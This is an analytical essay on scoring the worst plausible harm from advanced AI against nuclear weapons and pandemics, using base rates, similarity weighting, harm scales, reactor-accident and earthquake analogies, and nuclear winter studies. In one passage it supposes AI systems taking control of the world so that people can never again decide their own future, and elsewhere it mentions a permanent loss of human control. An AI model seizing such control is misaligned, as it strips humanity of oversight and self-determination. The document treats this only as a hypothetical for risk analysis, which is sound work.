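# Scoring how destructive advanced AI could be, compared with nuclear and biological weapons

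## Why forecasters score technologies on the harm they could do

Some forecasters estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence by comparing it with earlier technologies, especially nuclear and biological weapons. They want to know how often such technologies led to catastrophe and how often governments or scientists restrained them. To make the comparison, they code each technology, which means using a stated rule to give it a value on attributes such as its cost or how easily it spreads.

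One of these attributes is the destructive ceiling, the largest harm a technology could plausibly cause. This differs from the harm it has caused so far and the harm people expect it to cause. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities in war, but they could do far more harm than that. People disagree about how high the ceiling is for AI, and a forecast can depend heavily on the answer.

### Base rates and reference classes

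A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. A driver deciding whether to insure a parked car against theft can find out what share of similar cars in the neighbourhood were stolen last year and use that share as the probability. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence, cites psychologists who favour this method. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts based on past cases tend to be more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust.

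The car is an easy case because one parked car is much like another. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) compares it with two harder cases. In the first, a patient asks her physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician has records of earlier patients, but they differed from her in age, weight, blood pressure, surgeon and hospital, so the answer depends on which records the physician counts. In the second, an investor wants the probability of a war in the Middle East within a year. He has to decide whether to count ancient wars or only those since 1945, and whether a three-year war counts once or three times. No past case matches the present one in every respect, but if he ignores the differences, most of the cases he counts will be barely relevant.

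AI fits several reference classes. Freitas-Groff classifies it as a newly intelligent species, an alleged threat of human extinction, a major invention, a powerful organisation like a state or company, and a consumer product that may have serious defects. Each class has its own frequency, and depending on how one combines them, the starting estimate for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Conversable Economist's *reference class forecasting an origin story from daniel kahneman* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's advice for problems that fit more than one class, which is to compare the statistics of several classes. If they agree, the answer is probably about right. If they disagree, as they do for AI, the forecaster should think some more.

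Forecasters call the resulting dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, since some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. That is fair, but forecasters still need a way to choose. The forum post *Multitudinous outside views* argues that before picking any class, a forecaster must already have some idea of which events are similar, and in what way.

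A yes-or-no answer to whether AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons is too crude, because AI may be close to them on one attribute and far from them on another, and either answer leaves one of these out. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, because both carry irreversible risks and have peaceful and hostile uses. But the paper stresses that they spread differently. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public.

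### Weighting past cases by similarity

The alternative is to keep every past case and let the closer ones count for more. Each past technology gets a similarity weight, a number that grows as its scores approach those of AI. The estimate is then a weighted average of what happened:

estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If every weight is the same, the formula gives the base rate across all cases. If only exact matches get any weight, it gives the base rate among exact matches, of which there may be none. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) describes the formula as a continuous spectrum between those two extremes.

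They also derive the similarity-weighted average from a condition on reasonable belief. If two doctors with separate records both conclude that an operation will probably succeed, they should still conclude that after pooling their records. More exactly, the probability drawn from the pooled records should lie between the doctors' separate probabilities. If the order of the cases also doesn't matter and a few technical conditions hold, beliefs must take the form of a similarity-weighted average.

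The weights still need a rule. Gilboa and colleagues use one in which they fall exponentially with distance:

weight = e^(−distance)

On a single attribute, the distance is the gap between two scores multiplied by a number that represents how much the attribute matters. With several attributes, the forecaster squares each gap, multiplies it by that attribute's importance, adds the results and takes the square root.

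This example of the arithmetic uses three invented technologies, A, B and C. Their only attribute is the destructive ceiling, scored on a scale that starts at 1. The outcome is whether states agreed to give the technology up, which they did only for C. The forecaster wants to estimate the probability that states will also give up a new, fourth technology. A one-point difference in score counts as a distance of one.

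| Past technology | Ceiling score | Given up? | Weight if the newcomer scores 4 | Weight if the newcomer scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Estimate | | | 84% | 4% |

The plain base rate is one in three. With similarity weights, the same three cases give an estimate of 84% for a newcomer that scores 4 and about 4% for one that scores 1. If the forecaster decides that the ceiling matters less and counts each point of difference as half a unit of distance, the estimates become 63% and 12%. The result therefore depends on how the forecaster scores the newcomer and how much they think the ceiling matters.

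Gilboa and colleagues want to replace the forecaster's second judgment with a calculation. Their procedure predicts each past case from all the others and picks the importance that makes the total squared error smallest. This is sensible with hundreds of patients, but it fails with only A, B and C, because the error keeps shrinking however large the importance gets, and the forecast ends up copying the nearest case. Billot and colleagues warn that the formula may be unreasonable for very small databases, since with a single past case it would predict that case's outcome with certainty for every new one. Few dangerous technologies have been studied well enough to score, so in practice somebody will have to choose the importance by hand.

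There is some evidence that the general approach works. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a similarity-based method forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In a separate test on private-equity decisions, a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker, which is a warning against reasoning about AI from the atomic bomb alone. But a list of past technologies doesn't gain new cases every year as films do, and the harm from each technology has to be estimated, while film revenues are recorded in dollars.

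Gilboa and colleagues set out two limits that apply with some force to AI. The first is that their average cannot follow a trend. If an outcome occurred in 10% of cases with a score of 1, 20% of those with a score of 2, and so on up to 40% at a score of 4, a sensible person would guess 50% for a score of 5, but the formula can never go above 40%. In the invented example, a new technology with a ceiling of 10 gets the same 84% as one with a ceiling of 4, because C is still its nearest neighbour and the relative weights do not change. The formula therefore cannot reflect a belief that AI's ceiling is higher than that of every earlier technology.

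The other limit is that cases can influence one another. The parties to a war learn from earlier wars, while one patient's operation rarely changes the next patient's chances. Gilboa and colleagues say that their definition does not suit the war example. Arms control is probably more like war than surgery, since governments negotiating over one weapon know what happened with the previous one. It therefore seems safer to treat a similarity-weighted estimate for AI as an orderly starting point than as an objective probability.

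### Why the ceiling belongs among the attributes

The two outcomes to forecast are catastrophe and restraint. Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. Extinction, the death of all humans, is a separate outcome with a much higher threshold. Restraint means an actor's decision not to develop, deploy, spread or use a technology it had reason to want.

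The maximum harm a technology could do affects both whether it can cause a catastrophe and how willing governments are to give it up. A technology that could kill a few thousand people at worst cannot cause a catastrophe, however badly people manage it. A high maximum makes catastrophe possible but does not make it likely. Governments have more reason to give up a useful technology if they think it could ruin them, whether or not they are right. A list of attributes that included cost and ease of spread but not maximum harm would score a bicycle much like a cheap, easily copied pathogen.

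The historical record is more useful for forecasting restraint than catastrophe. States have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so there are cases of restraint to count. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, so every past case counts as zero for catastrophe, and any weighted average of those cases is also zero. To get a usable estimate of catastrophe, forecasters need some further assumption about events that have not happened.

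### The dispute over AI's score

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear and biological dangers is a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. They said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

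The headline goes further than the sentence, because people can agree that two dangers both deserve priority without agreeing that their worst cases are equally bad or equally likely. The statement also doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. That was partly deliberate. According to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, the organisers kept it short to make severe risks easier to discuss. The signatures are decent evidence that many well-informed people would set a high ceiling on the harm AI could do, but they don't help to work out what the score should be.

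Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, describes a project that started from the opposite hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. To examine the most harm AI could do, they asked only whether it could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but could not rule it out, so the project did not establish the low score it had expected. It also considered only extinction, which left out disasters that a few million people might survive but that could still be catastrophic.

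Other critics of the 2023 statement objected to its priorities. TechTarget reported the view that society should instead address bias in existing AI systems. Someone can hold that view and still give a high score to the most harm AI could do, so it shouldn't count as a low score.

Part of the disagreement comes from the words people use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practices continue. But "catastrophic" there could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people, and financial damage need not involve any deaths. The survey is useful, but it doesn't show the most harm AI could do, so it isn't strong evidence for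 a high score. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, quotes the complaint that machine learning research has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk.

If the new technology in the invented example were AI, people could agree on the history, the formula and how much the ceiling matters, and still get 84% and 4% because they disagree about how high AI's ceiling is. That makes it unclear whether scoring the ceiling can help the forecast. One worry is that the method is circular, with forecasters putting their fears into the score and getting them back as a base rate. A score could still be useful if people had to defend it with evidence about what AI systems can do, but they would first need to agree on what "the largest harm a technology could plausibly cause" means.

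## What "maximum plausible harm" means and how to put it on a scale

People use a technology's "worst case" to mean at least five quantities. For nuclear weapons, these range from about 200,000 deaths to the death of every human.

| Quantity | Rough value for nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Worst harm so far | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 |
| Expected harm | 5 million deaths a year, using an invented probability |
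| Worst harm from one use | Several million deaths, from a large warhead over a very large city |
| Worst harm from all existing stocks | More than 5 billion deaths |
| Worst harm physically possible | Extinction |

Expected harm is an average, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. The table assumes that a war killing 5 billion people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which gives an average of 5 million deaths a year. The average is a poor guide to the worst case, because there would be no deaths in nearly every year, but most of humanity would die in a year when the war happened.

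For existing nuclear stocks, the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a study in which more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, which own almost nine-tenths of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads. Most would starve because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, although other modellers expect much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But states held more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and no law of physics prevents them from building many more and spreading them over every inhabited region.

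None of the five is the destructive ceiling. The worst harm so far is too low, because a technology can do more harm than it has already done. The worst harm physically possible is too high, because by that standard even a kitchen knife could cause extinction, since one person could in principle stab everyone. The harm from existing stocks is a sensible choice for nuclear weapons, because analysts can count warheads. It works badly for AI, because anyone with a model's weights can copy it and the systems people fear most may not exist yet.

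### The probability inside "plausible"

The obvious objection to the knife example is that it isn't plausible, which means that it is too unlikely to count. A forecaster therefore has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. With that number, the definition becomes exact: the ceiling at cut-off p is the largest loss whose probability is at least p. The probability of a loss here means the chance of losing that much or more, so in symbols:

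ceiling(p) = the largest x for which P(loss ≥ x) ≥ p

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, and a 0.4% chance that it will kill everyone. If an outcome needs at least a 1% chance to count as plausible, AI's maximum plausible harm is a catastrophe short of extinction. If the cut-off is 0.1%, the maximum is extinction, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

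Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still give AI different scores if they use different cut-offs. Using the same cut-off can also hide large disagreements. At a cut-off of 0.1%, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 20% both count AI as capable of extinction, though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Reporting the ceiling at several cut-offs avoids some of this confusion.

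The forecaster also needs to fix a period, because a loss that is very unlikely this year may be fairly likely over a century. They need to state their assumptions too. If the nuclear powers became close friends, a huge nuclear war would be less likely, and the ceiling at any given cut-off would fall even if they kept every warhead. To avoid this, a forecaster can ask how much harm would follow if somebody used the weapons to kill as many people as possible. Vermeer's team at RAND did something similar when it asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Assuming intent is closer to what most people mean by "could", but the forecaster has to assume it for every technology on the list.

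### Deaths, shares and severity levels

The simplest unit is deaths. Counts can run from one to 8 billion, so a logarithmic scale is easier to use than raw numbers. Each extra point means ten times as many deaths, so a thousand deaths score 3, a million score 6, and extinction scores 9.9.

Harm can also be measured as the share of humanity killed, which helps to compare events from different centuries. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1% to 5% of the world's population. The same share today would be 80 million to 400 million people.

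The choice of scale affects the similarity weights because they depend on the distance between scores. For example, three technologies that could kill at most a thousand people, a million people and a tenth of humanity would score 3, 6 and 8.9 on the logarithmic scale. If AI could cause extinction, it would score 9.9, one point from the third technology and much further from the other two. Measured by share of humanity, AI would be 90 percentage points from the third technology and nearly 100 from the other two. The three would then get similar weights, and the forecast would move back towards the plain base rate.

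On the logarithmic scale, going from killing a tenth of humanity to extinction adds one point, the same as going from 10 deaths to 100. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad because it also prevents all future generations will find that step much too small.

MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose survey of 272 experts appeared in the previous section, used ordered levels instead. It defined five levels for each of ten kinds of harm, including these three:

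| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
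| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If an event did several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied. This suits a survey, because people can answer without converting every harm into the same unit. But the scale is much less useful for measuring maximum harm, because an event that kills 2 million people gets the same score as one that kills everyone. Nuclear weapons, a bad pandemic and a hostile superintelligence would all score 5. The scale also has no level for a financial loss of $50 billion.

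A scale like this also sets an exchange rate between deaths and money. MIT FutureTech's top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a definition of global catastrophe by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković with a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, which is $1 million a death. The choice of exchange rate, which few readers would notice, can therefore change the financial part of a score a lot.

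The scales differ most over harms that involve no deaths. Suppose AI systems kept everyone alive but took control of the world, so that people could never again decide their own future. This would score zero by share of humanity killed, and the logarithmic scale couldn't score it, because zero has no logarithm. MIT FutureTech's scale would presumably put it at level 5, next to authoritarian lock-in. The usual definition of existential risk would place it alongside extinction, because ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that the definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It is probably best to score deaths and permanence separately. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a forecaster who gives AI the highest score expects everyone to die.

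### Dupuy's lethality index

The military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to put weapons from across history on one scale. He directed the group that produced *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study for the US Army that covered weapons from the long Macedonian pike of the fourth century BC to the atomic bomb. According to the Dupuy Institute, the Army supplied the definition of lethality, which was a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or make equipment ineffective in a given period.

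Dupuy's team scored each weapon on features such as range, accuracy, reliability and the number of targets a strike could hit. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is the Deadliest Weapon in History* (2023), a sword scores 20, an automatic grenade launcher 1.5 million and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb 661.5 million, about 33 million times the sword's score.

The index has the advantage of a stated rule, so a critic can challenge the figure for range or accuracy without disputing the whole score. But it measures only what one weapon can do in a given time, leaving out how many weapons exist and what happens to a society after the attack. In an annex to the study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, the historian Theodore Ropp wrote that little was known about "what punishment modern industrial societies can suffer and still remain viable". The number of deaths from a large nuclear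 war would depend heavily on how much damage those societies could withstand.

The study also found that the atomic bomb was the only new weapon whose invention alone changed the balance of power. With other weapons, armies gained an advantage when they worked out new tactics. This is a serious problem for a similar index for AI, because a model has no blast radius and the harm it does depends on what people let it control and what it helps them make. The study's index counts damage to equipment but has no way to count a permanent loss of human control.

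### Legal thresholds

Laws about catastrophic AI harm also need numbers, but these set minimums. Suppose a law makes developers report any incident that could kill more than 50 people. A system that could kill 60 people and one that could kill everyone would both be over that threshold.

Lawmakers have good reason to set such a number low, because they want developers to take precautions long before the worst case. A forecaster would be misreading the law by entering 50 deaths as AI's ceiling, or by concluding from the word "catastrophic" that the ceiling must be very high.

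### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when companies that wanted to build reactors in the United States described the "maximum credible accident" at each plant. Parillo (2019), in *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria*, defines this as an accident that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other that seemed credible during the plant's lifetime. The definition doesn't state how likely an accident must be to count as credible. Parillo quotes a 1959 report in which the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, complained that companies' estimates varied widely. The commission attributed this to differences in plant design, "but even more" to differences in engineering judgment.

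One suggestion was to judge whether an accident was credible by counting the failures needed to cause it. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri, 2022) quotes the physicist David Okrent's account of this rule. An accident was credible if one broken part or one operator's mistake could cause it. If it needed more than three or four independent failures at the same time, engineers might treat it as incredible. The rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the failures are independent, and one electrical fire can disable several safety systems. Clifford Beck, who led the Commission's work on where to build reactors, told a congress in Rome in 1959 that an objective definition of a credible accident was "inherently impossible".

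The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) told applicants to plan for an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one. It acknowledged that accidents worse than the usual upper limit were conceivable, though highly improbable. Partly for that reason, it also required a minimum distance between a reactor and any densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people.

The cut-off made a large difference to the worst case. Companies generally assumed that the reactor core would melt but that the containment building around it would hold. A 1957 government study considered what would happen if the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. The study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at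 around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in a large reactor might breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that they could no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue that it was extremely unlikely. The Commission's staff eventually adopted an informal goal of a one in a million chance of a major accident, and a one in ten million chance for any single way it might happen.

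Writing down the cut-off did not settle which accidents to include. One much-disputed case was a routine fault followed by a failure of the emergency shutdown system. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. With a cut-off of one in ten million, engineers could ignore the accident if they accepted General Electric's estimate, but had to plan for it if they accepted the other experts' estimates. Wellock notes that checking such small probabilities would take generations of operating experience. Engineers can at least test a reactor's parts one at a time, which may not be possible with a future AI system.

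In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer suggested a better approach, which was for regulators to consider a whole range of accidents and plot the probability of each against the amount of radioactive material it would release. He drew his curve to show which risks were acceptable, but a forecaster could use the same two axes to show the maximum plausible harm at each probability cut-off. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated probabilities as well as consequences. In it, the commission complained that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the harm.

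### The largest possible earthquake

Seismologists have asked whether past earthquakes are enough to establish how large one can get. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each extra point of magnitude. A standard model assumes this pattern continues up to some maximum magnitude and then stops. If a region's earthquake catalogue showed where it stops, engineers would know the worst earthquake a power station there might face.

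Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) showed in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude* that an earthquake catalogue alone can't establish the maximum magnitude. When they calculated a range for the maximum, there was always some chance that the range had no upper end. They also tried a Bayesian method, which starts with a spread of possible maximums and updates it with the data. Without a limit on that initial spread, the resulting probabilities did not add up to a finite total. A limit fixed this, but the answer then depended so much on the limit chosen that they called the results "essentially meaningless".

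If a region has had no magnitude 9.5 earthquake in a thousand years, such earthquakes may be impossible there, or they may happen once every 10,000 years. The earthquake catalogue would look much the same either way. Vanneste, Merino and colleagues (2014) point out in *Maximum magnitude in the Lower Rhine Graben* that seismologists know for certain only that the maximum is at least as large as the largest earthquake on record. In the region they studied, the largest recorded earthquake was a magnitude 5.7 in 1756, but geological traces suggest prehistoric ones of up to 6.7.

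Even a longer record may be too short to test a proposed maximum reliably. In *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014) used Japan's record of 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 since the year 684 to test a maximum of 9.0 against the physically absurd alternative of no maximum. Even then, if there were no maximum, the test would wrongly keep the 9.0 limit about 7% of the time, which they considered hardly tolerable where safety is at stake. Reducing that error to one in 10,000, with a 5% chance of rejecting a correct limit, would take about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit of the proposed maximum, and Japan has 35.

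Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic. They argue that newer methods suit the problem better, and they give upper confidence bounds for earthquakes at Groningen in the Netherlands. But Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*, conclude that seismologists should dismiss any estimate that relies only on a fault zone's own earthquakes.

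Some seismologists prefer to estimate the largest earthquake likely in a fixed period rather than the largest possible at any time, which is very close to setting a ceiling with a probability cut-off. *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon* (Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl, 2013) estimated this for the area around Cologne. Over 50 years, the magnitude with a 50% chance of being exceeded was 4.69, and the magnitude with a 5% chance was 6.06. An earthquake of magnitude 6.06 near the city could cause losses of $14.5 billion. Lowering the cut-off to 1% raised the loss estimate to more than $100 billion. Extending the period to 100,000 years raised the magnitude at the 50% cut-off from 4.69 to 7.80, but that figure depended on assuming that no earthquake above magnitude 8 could happen.

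Nuclear weapons and AI have much shorter records than Japanese earthquakes, so the worst harm so far is an even weaker guide to their ceilings. Any estimate has to rely mainly on understanding how the harm would happen. Holschneider and colleagues likewise recommend physical models of how particular faults behave. This is harder for AI because the definition requires the probability of a given loss by every possible route, and some of those routes may not have occurred to anyone. A ceiling based on a list of known scenarios could therefore easily be too low.

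*Dark Speculation* suggests a way to make the list longer. One team would write detailed stories of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A US government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method could also lower some estimates of AI's maximum plausible harm, because putting a probability on a frightening story may reveal that it needs several unlikely steps.

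## How well the ceilings of nuclear and biological weapons are known

Forecasters who compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons need scores for those weapons too, and experts have not settled them. A large nuclear war would probably kill hundreds of millions of people directly, but experts disagree about whether billions more would starve afterwards. The ceiling for biological weapons is even less certain. The deadliest attack on record killed about 30,000 people, while some researchers think a future one could kill everyone.

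### Deaths from the bombs and deaths from hunger

Even the death toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is uncertain by a factor of two. Estimates for a future war have to come from models. The figure of more than 5 billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is the work of Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 estimated how many people would starve after wars of different sizes. Jehn's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), an overview for a United Nations panel, describes theirs as a comprehensive model of the food system. These are four of their six scenarios:

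| War | Weapons | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
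| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest war would directly kill about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which is below the 10% of humanity that counts as a catastrophe. Hunger would kill about 80%. If Xia's team is right, even the medium war between India and Pakistan would be a catastrophe, because 14% of humanity would starve. Without famine, the largest war might not reach the 10% threshold. The direct figure covers only the explosions. Fallout and the loss of hospitals, electricity and clean water would add to it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

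### Fires, soot, crops and trade

A famine on this scale would require cities to burn, the soot to rise high enough to block sunlight for years, crops to fail and governments to leave people without food. Experts disagree about all of these steps, but more about some than others.

How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends heavily on how high it rises. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains that rain and settling remove soot fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere. Soot can last for years in the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, and a firestorm can lift it that high. A firestorm forms when there is enough fuel for separate fires to merge and drive a powerful column of hot air upwards. With less fuel, the wind pushes a line of fire across the city and the smoke stays lower.

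Scientists at Los Alamos think most of the soot would stay low. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the smallest war in the table, from the fireballs to the effects on climate. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual assumption of 5 million, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than in earlier studies and were statistically significant only for the first five years.

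They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the upper part of the weather layer, and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. This suggests that the two sides mostly agree about what soot does once it is high up. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, likewise traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

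Alan Robock, a climate scientist who worked on the famine study, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations used too little fuel and too much wind, and covered too short a time. The simulations also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which pushes smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team tried a range of fuel loads and argued that their winds were gentle enough for a firestorm. They accepted that the point about clouds would take more work to resolve. The cloud objection is probably the most serious, since Jehn lists later research on how this heat helps soot reach the stratosphere. Jehn adds that other scientists can't reproduce the result because they can't easily get the data and code from Los Alamos.

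Both sides cite wildfires. Huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. Xia's team takes this as evidence that soot from burning cities would do the same, while Reisner and colleagues think large forest fires support their own conclusion. The fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table would have to put 250 times as much there. The fires confirm that smoke can rise this way but leave open how much soot a burning city would send up.

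*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) also modeled this war, simulating individual fire plumes and feeding their soot into a global climate model. Jehn cites it as evidence that the cooling depends on how much burnable material one assumes. According to Jehn, existing estimates of how well modern cities burn range from low enough to make nuclear winter impossible to high enough to guarantee it. The answer may also differ for the largest war, which would involve 44 times as many weapons as the Los Alamos scenario, each nearly seven times as powerful. Predicting no famine after that war would require extrapolating far beyond the Los Alamos result.

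The number of weapons that would be used is also uncertain. The National Academies committee found that some analysts had assumed each side would use its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely, and it suggested 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war. At the study's launch, the National Academies advised researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for planners, but a ceiling is by definition an extreme case, and the nuclear powers own far more than 2,000 warheads.

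Crops would suffer badly if the soot did reach the stratosphere. In the model by Xia and colleagues, 5 million tonnes of soot cut the calories from major crops by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. The drop was up to 50% with 47 million tonnes and about 90% with 150 million. Jehn points out that nobody has calibrated the crop models for such dim light, and the first experiments in growth chambers are still under way.

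The number of deaths then depends on what people do. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop, that each country would feed as many people as possible at survival level and leave nothing for the rest, and that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Under these assumptions, a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. In the same model, there would be enough food for everyone after that war if people ate all of the livestock grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

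Jehn cites other researchers who think that continued trade, aid and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the deaths even in a severe nuclear winter. Jehn wrote the overview with help from an organisation that develops emergency foods, so its assessment of them may be a little optimistic. But Jehn also warns that export bans could spread from country to country, as they began to do in the much smaller rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. Governments seem unlikely to share food equally just after a nuclear war, so the figure of 5.3 billion is pessimistic but not absurd.

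Other omissions make the estimate too low. Countries under attack would produce less fertiliser and pesticide. One estimate in Jehn's overview is that shortages of such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, with part of that loss adding to the damage from cold. Speakers at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, stressed how easily global supply chains could break down. Fishing would not make up for the lost harvests, because fish stocks would also suffer.

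The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is greatest for the fires and for human behaviour. Its remit excluded fallout. The next large assessment will come from a group of 21 scientists. They will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

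Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The laboratories have an interest in weapons that make a credible threat, and threatening a first strike is less credible if even a successful one would starve the country that launched it. Ross openly sides with the civilian scientists but acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral. These motives are a good reason to want independent replication, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

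### How the nuclear ceiling moved

The accepted worst case for nuclear weapons has changed several times, mostly because scientists learned more about the world around the bomb.

The earliest and most extreme worry about nuclear weapons was that the first test might kill everyone. During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, did calculations suggesting that an explosion might set off runaway fusion in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division.

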